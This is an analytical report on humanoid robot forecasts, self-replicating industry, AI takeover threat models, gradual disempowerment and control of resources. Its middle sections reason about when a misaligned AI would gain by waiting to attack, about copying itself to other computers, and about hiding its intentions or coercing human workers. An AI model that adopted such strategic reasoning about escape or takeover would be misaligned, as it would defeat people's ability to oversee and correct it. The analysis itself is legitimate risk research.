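| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | In October 2026 he expected the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things by December | In January 2026 he said Tesla's factories weren't using them "in a material way" |
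| January 2026 | No significant production until about the end of 2026 | Production started by October 2026, but Tesla gave no numbers |

The last target was much more cautious and has held up best. On Tesla's earnings call that January, Musk said Optimus was still in research and development. He had also warned that early production would be very slow (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

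In October 2026 Tesla announced that its factory in Fremont, California, had made its first production-quality robots. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla didn't publish a price or say how many it had made. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a new target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. That is over a million a year, twice as many humanoids as Denain and Rivière think the world's current output of reducers could support. They also count about 50 actuators in each hand of the latest Optimus, so it may need far more small gearboxes than the simple robot they used for that calculation.

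A rough way to correct Musk's dates is to assume they will keep slipping at the same rate. In the 27 months between July 2024 and October 2026, the date for supplying other companies slipped by at least 12 months. At that rate, deliveries that are now due in 14 months would take about 25, until late 2028. Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and the calculation understates the slip because the July 2024 target was for high production, while the new one is only for first deliveries.

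Musk's account of what Optimus still lacks bears on the dispute over whether minds or bodies are the main obstacle. *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tesla lacks training data and wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising in an "Optimus Academy". That fits Cotra's view that minds are the main problem, although collecting the data this way would require thousands of robots. Lee's two main objections also appear in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), which reports that Musk listed mechanical reliability and working life as unsolved and that Tesla still finds the hands the hardest part of the hardware.

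### What forecasters expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus, members of the public estimate the chances of future events. One question there is whether, before 2030, a commercially available, general-purpose robot will be able to learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave this a 74 per cent chance, up from 42 per cent in October 2025. The rise is large, but 1X already sells its NEO robot for $20,000, and the question doesn't require the robot to be reliable.

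Forecasters were much less confident about Tesla. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the company an 18 per cent chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. Metaculus (2024) counts 1,000 identical robots as mass production, which Tesla would make in about eight hours at Musk's target of 20,000 a week. Since Tesla has now started production, 18 per cent is probably too low. The median forecast for when American consumers would be able to buy a Tesla robot was May 2029.

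Another forecast looks too high. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), a Metaculus question with only 23 forecasters, had an estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for household work before 2031. If output doubles every nine months from 55,000 in 2026, companies will have made about 3.7 million humanoids of every kind by then. For the forecast to be right, output would have to grow faster than that, or nearly all of the robots would have to go to homes.

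Sceptics have also been wrong. State of AI predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall as companies struggled to find uses for them, but funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* maintains that the doubts about the product were reasonable. The mistake was to assume that investors would wait for useful robots before investing. This weakens the comparison with Starship, since humanoid makers can apparently grow for some time without making a profit. It also means that growth in funding or shipments is poor evidence that the robots are useful.

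### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years.

| Observation | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids made | Wants to track the rate of production | A rapid rise, even in mediocre robots, would suggest he is wrong |
| Hands | Wants to track progress, and to know whether good hands are impossible or just unprofitable | Poor hands would matter less if robots were cheap and reliable |
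| General skills | No progress would make her forecast later | Faster progress than he expects would make his earlier |
| Cost and ease of repair | – | Faster progress than he expects would make his forecast earlier |
| Specialised machines doing more of the work | Counts as progress, and its absence would make her forecast later | People remain essential unless humanoids spread too |

The last row shows their main disagreement about evidence. Lee expects companies to pair specialised robots with people, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will stay essential. Cotra would conclude from the same progress that machines were taking over more of the stack, although she accepts that the last few tasks might need humanoids or something more exotic.

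By late 2026 the number of humanoid robots was rising fast enough to be evidence against Lee's view, but most of the growth came from robots that greet visitors. The best test of his view would be how much repair the robots need, but their makers publish very little about that. Cotra's measure also lacks data, because nobody has mapped the stack.

Researchers could survey a sample of sites instead of making the full map. They could choose 100 at random from a list of mines, chemical works, chip plants and power stations, and ask the managers of each how many positions they must staff to maintain output for a month. Repeating the survey at the same sites every year would show whether the number was falling.

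## Judging what changes when AI systems no longer depend on people

Cotra connects self-sufficiency with the risk that misaligned AI systems, whose aims conflict with what people want, might kill everyone. If they did so while they still depended on people, she writes, "they would be taking themselves down with us". Dependence on people therefore looks like a restraint on AI, and self-replicating industry would remove it.

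### The argument in steps

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems stop without electricity, repairs and new chips | Physical fact |
| 2. People do much of the work behind those supplies, and machines couldn't take it over in time | Fact in 2026, but it could change |
| 3. AI systems that killed everyone now would eventually stop too | Follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4. An AI system with aims opposed to ours would have to keep running to achieve them | Assumption about motives |
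| 5. It would foresee all this and plan accordingly | Assumption about motives and ability |
| 6. So it won't kill everyone while it depends on people | Follows from 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7. Once industry can reproduce itself without people, this reason for restraint is gone | Follows from 1 to 6 |

The physical steps of the argument are solid, but its assumptions about motives are weaker. An AI system might have an aim that it can achieve within a day, in which case the failure of its chips next year wouldn't deter it. The restraint also does nothing to stop a group of people from using an AI tool with no aims of its own to cause a catastrophe.

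Even a system that plans far ahead might not wait. Suppose an attack now would leave it running in the long term with probability *p*, and an attack after it became independent would do so with probability *q*. In the meantime, there is a chance *d* that people replace it. Waiting is the better choice if

*q* × (1 − *d*) > *p*

If *p* is 2 per cent and *q* is 80 per cent, waiting is better unless the chance of being replaced is above 97.5 per cent. That is a strong reason to wait, but developers replace their models often, and a system that was certain to be replaced within months would gain nothing by it. (It might do better to copy itself to another computer than to attack anyone.)

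### What killing everyone would take

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, reports that he and two colleagues tested the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction and set aside whether it would try. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves. They also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain very strong greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

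The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. The last is essential because someone or something would still have to reach the survivors after society collapsed. The AI would therefore need robots, or equivalent machines, to keep itself running and to kill those survivors. Without them it could destroy civilisation, but it would probably stop running before the last people died.

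A robot industry big enough for AI systems to stop depending on people would be hard to hide, and other countries could attack it while it was still small. But it might not need to be hidden, because companies would buy robots that could maintain a data centre or a mine, and nobody could tell from the robots alone what an AI system might do with them later.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could act through people. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people make weapons for an invented reason, and it could take as long as it liked. AI could indeed gain control long before it stopped depending on people. But the argument assumes that control, and how AI would gain it is a large part of what needs explaining.

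### Power without independence

Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, who could rarely use that dependence to remove them. Workers have leverage only if they know whom they are working for, can act together and can bear the consequences of refusing. An electrician who gets a repair order from a computer has no easy way to tell whether a person approved it.

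AI systems might get the human labor they need simply by paying for it. By the earlier estimate, keeping 20 power stations running would take about 1,800 people, not counting those who make spare parts. At $200,000 each, their wages would total $360 million a year, which a large company could afford. Cotra mentions that misaligned systems could also manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, perhaps in secret, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*.

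An AI system might also keep running on existing equipment for longer than the argument implies. If a tenth of the working chips fail each year, as assumed earlier, 1 per cent of today's stock would still work after about 44 years. A small AI population that needed only those chips could therefore last for decades without a chip plant. Solar panels could also last for decades, but robots would wear out much sooner. The survivors would have to build replacements from scrap, and if each generation were less precise than the last, the population would die out.

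So the restraint could end before AI systems are fully self-sufficient. The leftover equipment would only need to last until the AI systems learned how to replace it. A cautious system would still prefer to wait, because one bad accident could destroy a small stock of robots.

### Ability is not intent

An AI system that can sustain itself without people is not necessarily hostile to them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that more resources or freedom of action could help an AI system with almost any task, but they add that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped. They also insist that each step in a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence. A robot factory that runs without people is evidence about one step, but it doesn't show what aims the software running it has.

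Machines that could do without people might still stay under lawful control, as many powerful armies do. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, points out that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

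Both points are fair, but laws need enforcement. If machines also do the enforcing, a vote has effect only as long as they obey it. Independence from people doesn't make hostile aims more common among AI systems, but it makes misjudging a system's aims more dangerous. While AI systems need people, there is some chance of recovering from such a mistake by cutting off their power or parts. Once the systems no longer need people, people would have to rely on the systems' obedience, on other machines or on force.

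### Machines too small to see

The robot industry described so far would take years to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, has described a route that needs no mines or robot factories. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a tiny factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria that run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. If this is possible, AI could stop depending on people within weeks, and counting robots would give no warning.

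The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which he imagined a microscopic replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion. Drexler used the example to show that growth stops when the raw materials run out, but he also warned that tough replicators could outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. He called this "gray goo". He gave it two paragraphs and a note in the book, and magazines made it famous.

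Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA study of lunar factories, published the first detailed calculation of how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere in 2000. He found that waste heat would limit their speed. He assumed that turning living matter into machines takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. He calculated that replicators consuming the whole biosphere in about 20 months would warm the planet by around 4 °C, enough for people to notice.

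A rough check gives a similar answer. Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. Converting it all in 20 months would release about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Converting it in a week would release about 360 watts per square metre, more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

This rules out gray goo that spreads both quickly and secretly, but not Yudkowsky's scenario. People make up only about one part in 10,000 of living matter, so machines that attacked only people could produce far less heat.

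The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that such machines couldn't be built. He argued that to place one atom exactly, a machine would have to control all the atoms around it, and its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that living cells already build complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley replied that cells do their chemistry in water, which limits what they can make. Bacteria show that microscopic replicators can exist, but not that they could be made of diamond or metal.

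By 2004 Drexler himself was arguing, with Chris Phoenix, that nobody had a good reason to build free-roaming replicators, because machines fixed in place inside a small factory would be simpler and more efficient. That year, the Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too remote a prospect to concern regulators. Both arguments are more reassuring about accidents than about an AI system that wanted replicators for their own sake.

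Two engineering problems remain. First, new molecular machines rarely work the first time. Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI could work out most of the design by calculation. If it couldn't, it would need people or robots to do many laboratory experiments. Second, a microbe that kills people doesn't keep a data centre running, so the AI would need a second invention, either microscopic machines that can compute or ones that can make chips and power lines. Cotra imagines that AI programs might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines, but only after a long period of growth. Nobody has demonstrated either invention, so a forecaster should give this route a small probability with a very wide range.

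### People who can't switch the machines off

People can come to depend on machines as well. If AI systems run a city's water pumps, power grid and food deliveries, switching them off would cut the city's supplies. Each side could then hurt the other, and the side that could hold out longer would have the advantage. A data centre usually has backup fuel for a day or two, and many cities store little more than a day or two of treated water. If the AI systems had their own solar panels and a stock of chips, they could hold out for years.

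How disruptive it is to switch off an AI system depends on how many people could take over its work. A hypothetical water company has 40 pumping stations, and each needs one operator around the clock if the software stops. Covering every shift takes 4.4 people per station, or 176 in total. If the company has kept only 30, they can run six stations.

In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies had enough crews to drive to the substations and close the switches by hand, and they restored power within about six hours. A company that had dismissed those crews or removed the hand-operated switches would have taken longer.

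Having enough people doesn't help much if they have forgotten how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves operators to handle emergencies with less practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. Their thinking skills had declined more, and they had trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments.

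A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues found signs of a faster loss at four clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial and the patients may have differed between the two periods, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Neither study covers power stations or mines, where comparable measurements would be useful.

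Skills can also disappear when people retire without training successors. If careers last 40 years and a trade stops taking apprentices, a quarter of its skilled people will have retired after ten years and half after twenty. Large Chilean mines, for example, plan to hire mainly to replace people who retire. If machines made those recruits unnecessary, nobody would learn from the people who are leaving. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this to begin early, because people stop training for a job once they believe machines will soon do it.

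Institutions might similarly lose the ability to question machines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that organisations treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, they lose some of the expertise they need to challenge the next decision. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument fits what happened to the pilots.

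### When nobody seizes anything

Loss of control need not involve an attack. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might dominate people, which is the only form that resembles a conquest. They might instead undermine people's power to get what they want, or simply become the main influence on humanity's future.

Kulveit and colleagues explain how the other two could come about gradually, even if no AI system ever tried to gain power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they can't neglect human needs for long.

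As machines replace people, both reasons weaken. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Workers lose the power to strike, and their spending has less influence on what the economy makes. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Attempts to fix one system may also make people rely more on another. If the government supports everyone from taxes on AI, people depend on the government instead of employers.

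The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but matter less and less. For example, if their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of the economy would fall by 98 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford necessities.

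Self-replicating industry makes this worse because it could keep running even if people's basic needs went unmet. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the cruellest systems of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet those needs.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against this. It argues that wages may disappear, but people would still own the companies, land and machines, and would receive the income from them. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it heavily. The likely result is a few extremely powerful people, rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The paper also questions why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. It guesses that if AI systems do what their owners intend, universal disempowerment is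 about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* objects that critics tend to turn the argument into a more familiar one or leave the problem for future AI systems to solve. That may well be true of many critics, but the point about ownership still needs an answer.

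Much of the dispute depends on whether keeping people in charge slows growth every year or only once. Suppose people control 99 per cent of productive resources, and the other 1 per cent serves AI activity that is of no use to anyone. If oversight makes the human part grow ten percentage points a year more slowly, the two parts will be equal after about 46 years. Suppose instead that the economy doubles every year and people lose three months of growth once, while they check that their AI systems are safe. Their resources would end up 16 per cent smaller than they would have been, but would then grow as fast as the AI part.

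Kulveit and colleagues expect close human oversight to put firms at a lasting disadvantage, because they think it will always make them slower. According to the critique, owners will let AI systems run their businesses unsupervised and still collect the profits. That works only if the AI systems remain honest when nobody is watching. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests looking for evidence earlier, because people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, the drift will have begun while people still work in these firms.

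In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, since they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that would slow the change. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

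The objection is strong for the next few years and gets weaker as automation advances. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works only if someone needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore achieve the most while people still did essential work, but most of them may not see any reason to resist by then.

### What people could still withhold

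Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Withholding labour or supplies is one such way, and its effectiveness depends on how far automation has gone. The times below are rough judgements based on the earlier estimates for mines, power plants and chips.

| Stage | What people could still withhold | When AI systems would start to fail |
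|---|---|---|
| People do nearly all the physical work | Electricity, fuel, repairs, chips | Within hours or days |
| Machines run the sites, people repair them | Repairs, spare parts, some fuel deliveries | Within days to months |
| Machines also do the repairs, people make the hardest parts | Chips, precision tools, special materials | Over several years |
| Machines make nearly everything, people fill a few gaps | A few rare skills | When stocks run out, unless machines learn the skills first |
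| Machines need no one | No essential work or supplies, only consent and cooperation | Perhaps never |

As of October 2026, most of the AI production stack is in the first two stages. Sectors will move at different speeds, so an assessor should look for the supply that would run out soonest and that machines couldn't replace, which an average across sectors would hide. If only people can make an essential chemical, it gives them more leverage than many half-automated mines would.

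The table also omits who could withhold labor or supplies. At first, millions of miners, drivers, electricians and technicians could do so. By the third stage, it may be only a handful of companies that make chips and precision tools, and everyone else would have to hope those companies were willing to stop supplying the AI systems.

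## Judging who would control mines, energy and land

If the machines did exactly what their owners wanted, AI systems with aims of their own would no longer be the danger. But ownership would matter more than it does now, because the owner of a self-replicating industry could run it with very few people's cooperation.

### What stays scarce when labour can be manufactured

If robots can build robots, the price of their work falls towards the cost of making another robot. Factories can't make more high-grade ore, sunny land near a power line or mining permits, so the prices of those don't have to fall. Existing machines are scarce too, but only until their number has doubled a few times.

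In an invented example, the best copper mine spends $3,000 to produce a tonne, and the poorest mine that the world still needs spends $9,000. The price has to cover the poorest mine's costs, so the owner of the best mine earns a profit of $6,000 a tonne from having better ore. If robots halve every mine's costs, that profit falls to $3,000. But if a growing industry then needs ore that costs $12,000 a tonne to produce even with robots, the profit rises to $10,500. The owners of ore therefore get richer from industrial growth, not from cheap labour alone.

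Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's figures, but a supplier of a cheap input can have a lot of power if buyers can't do without that input. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Some car plants abroad stopped within weeks, and Elon Musk told investors that the restrictions were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot.

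### Who holds these things now

| Resource | Leading country | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Copper mined | Chile | 23% |
| Copper refined | China | 44% |
| Iron ore mined | Australia | 37% |
| Cobalt mined | DR Congo | 76% |
| Rare earths mined | China | 69% |
| Rare earths refined | China | about 90% |
| Aluminium smelted | China | 60% |
| New industrial robots installed | China | 54% |
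| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | China | over 97% |

All figures except those in the last row are for 2024. The mining and metal shares come from the US Geological Survey, the refined rare earths share from the International Energy Agency, and the industrial robots share from the International Federation of Robotics. The federation also found that Chinese companies made 57 per cent of the robots installed in China, so they supplied at least 31 per cent of the world's new robots, before counting exports.

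China is stronger in processing minerals than in mining them, and it buys most of the iron ore shipped by sea. In the first years of rapid growth, its refineries and machines would probably matter more than any country's ore, because they are already running. After several doublings, the advantage would shift towards countries with deposits and sites, since other countries could have built refineries by then.

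National shares show which government could stop the supply, but not who gets the profit. Chile's Spence mine, for example, belongs to an Australian company.

### What a two-year head start is worth

Binder writes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production". The general rule is

leader's advantage = 2^(head start / doubling time)

so the result depends heavily on which of the earlier doubling times applies.

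| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year head start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 20 months (half of output reinvested) | 2.3 times |
| 28 months (the same, with construction delays) | 1.8 times |
| 4 years (the first doubling of electricity output) | 1.4 times |

If AI agents made the economy grow only 3.8 percentage points a year faster, as in one RAND model, a two-year lead would make the leader's economy about 8 per cent larger.

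The rule also assumes that the rivals start equal. A country with a larger industry effectively has a head start equal to the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two industries' sizes. With a doubling time of one year, rounded figures for 2023 and 2024 give China these head starts over the United States.

| | China | United States | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|---|---|
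| Manufacturing output | $4.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 9 months |
| Electricity | 10,000 TWh | 4,400 TWh | 14 months |
| Industrial robots in use | 2.0 million | 0.4 million | 2.3 years |
| Steel | 1,005 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes | 3.7 years |

A two-year American lead in AI could therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on which of these turned out to be the bottleneck. By the manufacturing figure, which is the broadest, the US would be about 15 months ahead, or have 2.4 times China's output.

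### Could one country outgrow the rest?

As long as both countries double at the same steady rate, a fourfold advantage stays fourfold. For a lead to snowball, growth has to speed up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1, the follower starts with 0.5, and k is 0.1 a year. After five years they produce 2 and 0.67, so the leader's advantage has grown from two times to three. After nine years they produce 10 and 0.91, and it is eleven times. (In year ten the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then.)

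Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The US produces about 25 per cent of world output, and the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the US might reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70 per cent. (Eight times 25 per cent is more than 100 per cent, so Davidson presumably means an eightfold rise relative to everyone else, which gives 73 per cent.) The US and its allies already have more than half.

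No country makes everything it needs, either. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the losses would almost certainly be unequal, because a bloc without ASML's lithography machines would lose far more of its chip production than the bloc that had them. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one.

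Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the US. American AI systems might therefore earn the most by directing German workers in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks will become rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets. That may be true of software kept in a data centre, but if robots are sold by the million, buyers can still take them apart and copy them.

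Allies would also worry about being left behind by each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or promises that AI systems could enforce, might overcome this fear.

Forethought leaves out sabotage and war, which could matter more than any of these. In an economy that doubles every year, an attack that destroys half of the leader's factories sets it back one year, and erasing a fourfold lead would require destroying three-quarters of them. Attacking a bottleneck is much more efficient. In September 2019, drone and missile strikes on two Saudi oil sites stopped about half of the country's oil production. A rival with a quarter of the leader's output may also have nuclear weapons, which remain just as destructive however many drones the leader makes. Binder is right that an automated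 economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, and that a small population would no longer keep a state militarily weak. But rivals can see factories being built, so they have a reason to act before the leader pulls ahead.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated a contest between two blocs thousands of times under different assumptions. The leader's advantage faded in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs. The leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the assumptions. In 96 per cent of the extreme outcomes, a lead in technology helped the leader extend that lead. The setting for this effect ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Positive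 values produce the effect, so five runs in eight assumed it from the start.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the gap had reached fivefold. Restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains prevented the extreme outcome in 30 to 93 per cent of cases if the technology lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 3 to 12 per cent if it was. The model leaves out alliances, which could help either side.

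### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage. Such a state could be the first to build an industry with human-level AI even if it wasn't the first to develop that AI.

An authoritarian government's most obvious advantage would be its power to hold down consumption. At Binder's growth rate with construction delays, a dictatorship that reinvested everything would take 4.7 years to catch up with a democracy four times its size that consumed half its net output. China already invests about 40 per cent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. An authoritarian government can also overrule people who object to a mine or a power line.

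But high investment is not always useful, as China's many empty flats show. Democracies can also hold down consumption when they feel threatened, as the US did when it spent about 40 per cent of its output on the Second World War.

China's growth depended on openness as well as control. According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), rulers like China's faced a choice between tight control, which leads to stagnation, and looser control, which might bring down the regime. China's leaders kept political control but trained a skilled workforce, let scientists and businesspeople travel, and used foreign investment to bring in technology. China's record therefore shows how fast an authoritarian state can industrialise with access to other countries' knowledge and money, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that other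 countries have cut off.

Automation could make the rulers' choice easier because, if machines did the skilled work, a government could have modern industry without educating and connecting the people most likely to challenge it.

### States that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Binder makes a broader version of this argument. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks citizens lose influence over a government that no longer needs them to pay taxes or fight. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

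The US government depends heavily on taxpayers today. About half of its revenue comes from personal income tax and another third from payroll taxes, both of which mostly tax work.

Researchers disagree about how oil affects politics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time and found no sign that reliance on oil or minerals undermined democracy. They explain in the 2011 version that simple comparisons between countries can mislead, because an oil-rich dictatorship may differ from its democratic neighbours in many lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil.

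Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person each year became democratic at almost the same rate as others. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, the difference was fivefold. They think this is because foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Lall handled gaps in the data differently and also found a negative effect only after the takeovers.

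The timing helps in judging Binder's comparison because it suggests that the outcome depends on who receives the money. A state that owned the robots would resemble an oil state after 1980, but one that taxed thousands of independent robot owners would still have to bargain with them, though not with everyone else.

Most of this evidence is about the survival of existing dictatorships. Ross (2015) considers it well established that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) finds no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. There is less evidence that oil destroys democracies. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that Guyana's recent oil boom hasn't fundamentally changed its politics. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman)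 finds that where an oil industry is already established, even large increases in income have only a minor effect on the regime.

Whether resource money helps incumbents stay in power seems to depend on institutions. Brazil distributes some offshore oil royalties among its municipalities almost at random, which creates a good natural experiment. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak.

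The comparison with oil states supports the claim that automation would help existing dictatorships survive, which is narrower than Binder's. But the comparison may be too mild, because oil states still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978, striking oil workers shut down most of Iran's production and helped to bring down the Shah. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Obedient machines would not strike or refuse orders, and because no oil state has ever been able to do without both workers and soldiers, the research can't show what would happen in a state that could.

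### How automated firms could acquire the land

Companies could gain control of mines, energy and land by buying or renting them under existing law. In most countries the state owns the minerals and grants companies the right to extract them. Chile's constitution gives the state ownership of all mines, and miners hold concessions. Australian state governments grant mining leases. In China all land belongs to the state or to rural collectives, and a factory owner usually buys the right to use a site for up to 50 years. The US is unusual because private landowners can own the minerals under their land and sell them separately from the surface. American citizens and companies can also still stake claims to metals on much federal land under an 1872 law.

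No country lets an AI system own a field or a mining lease in its own name, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. But a company is a legal person and can own both, even if an AI system makes nearly all of its decisions. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but a director can meet that requirement and still approve whatever the software recommends. A 2021 Wyoming law allows companies to be managed partly or wholly by computer code.

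A firm whose machines get more out of a site can offer more for it than anyone else. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre a year on average, and solar developers often offer several times that. Each owner who accepts is better off, at least at first. If the tenant's industry doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large after five years, but a landowner with a 30-year lease at a fixed rent will still receive the same amount. When the lease ends, the owner gets the land back, but not the machines, the software or a workforce that knows how to run the site.

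Owning the machines may not be enough for control either. In 2022 Russian troops took several million dollars' worth of farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, then found that someone had locked it remotely. A land registry wouldn't show who can remotely lock the machines in a robot mine. An assessor should also find out who can dismiss the company's directors, who can update or disable the software, and who receives the profit.

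In principle, one company could come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. Davidson considers a firm that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the firm's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, the firm would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, and its rivals would be growing too. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling soon after human-level AI arrives, although he later added that it becomes more plausible if AI software first improves itself very rapidly.

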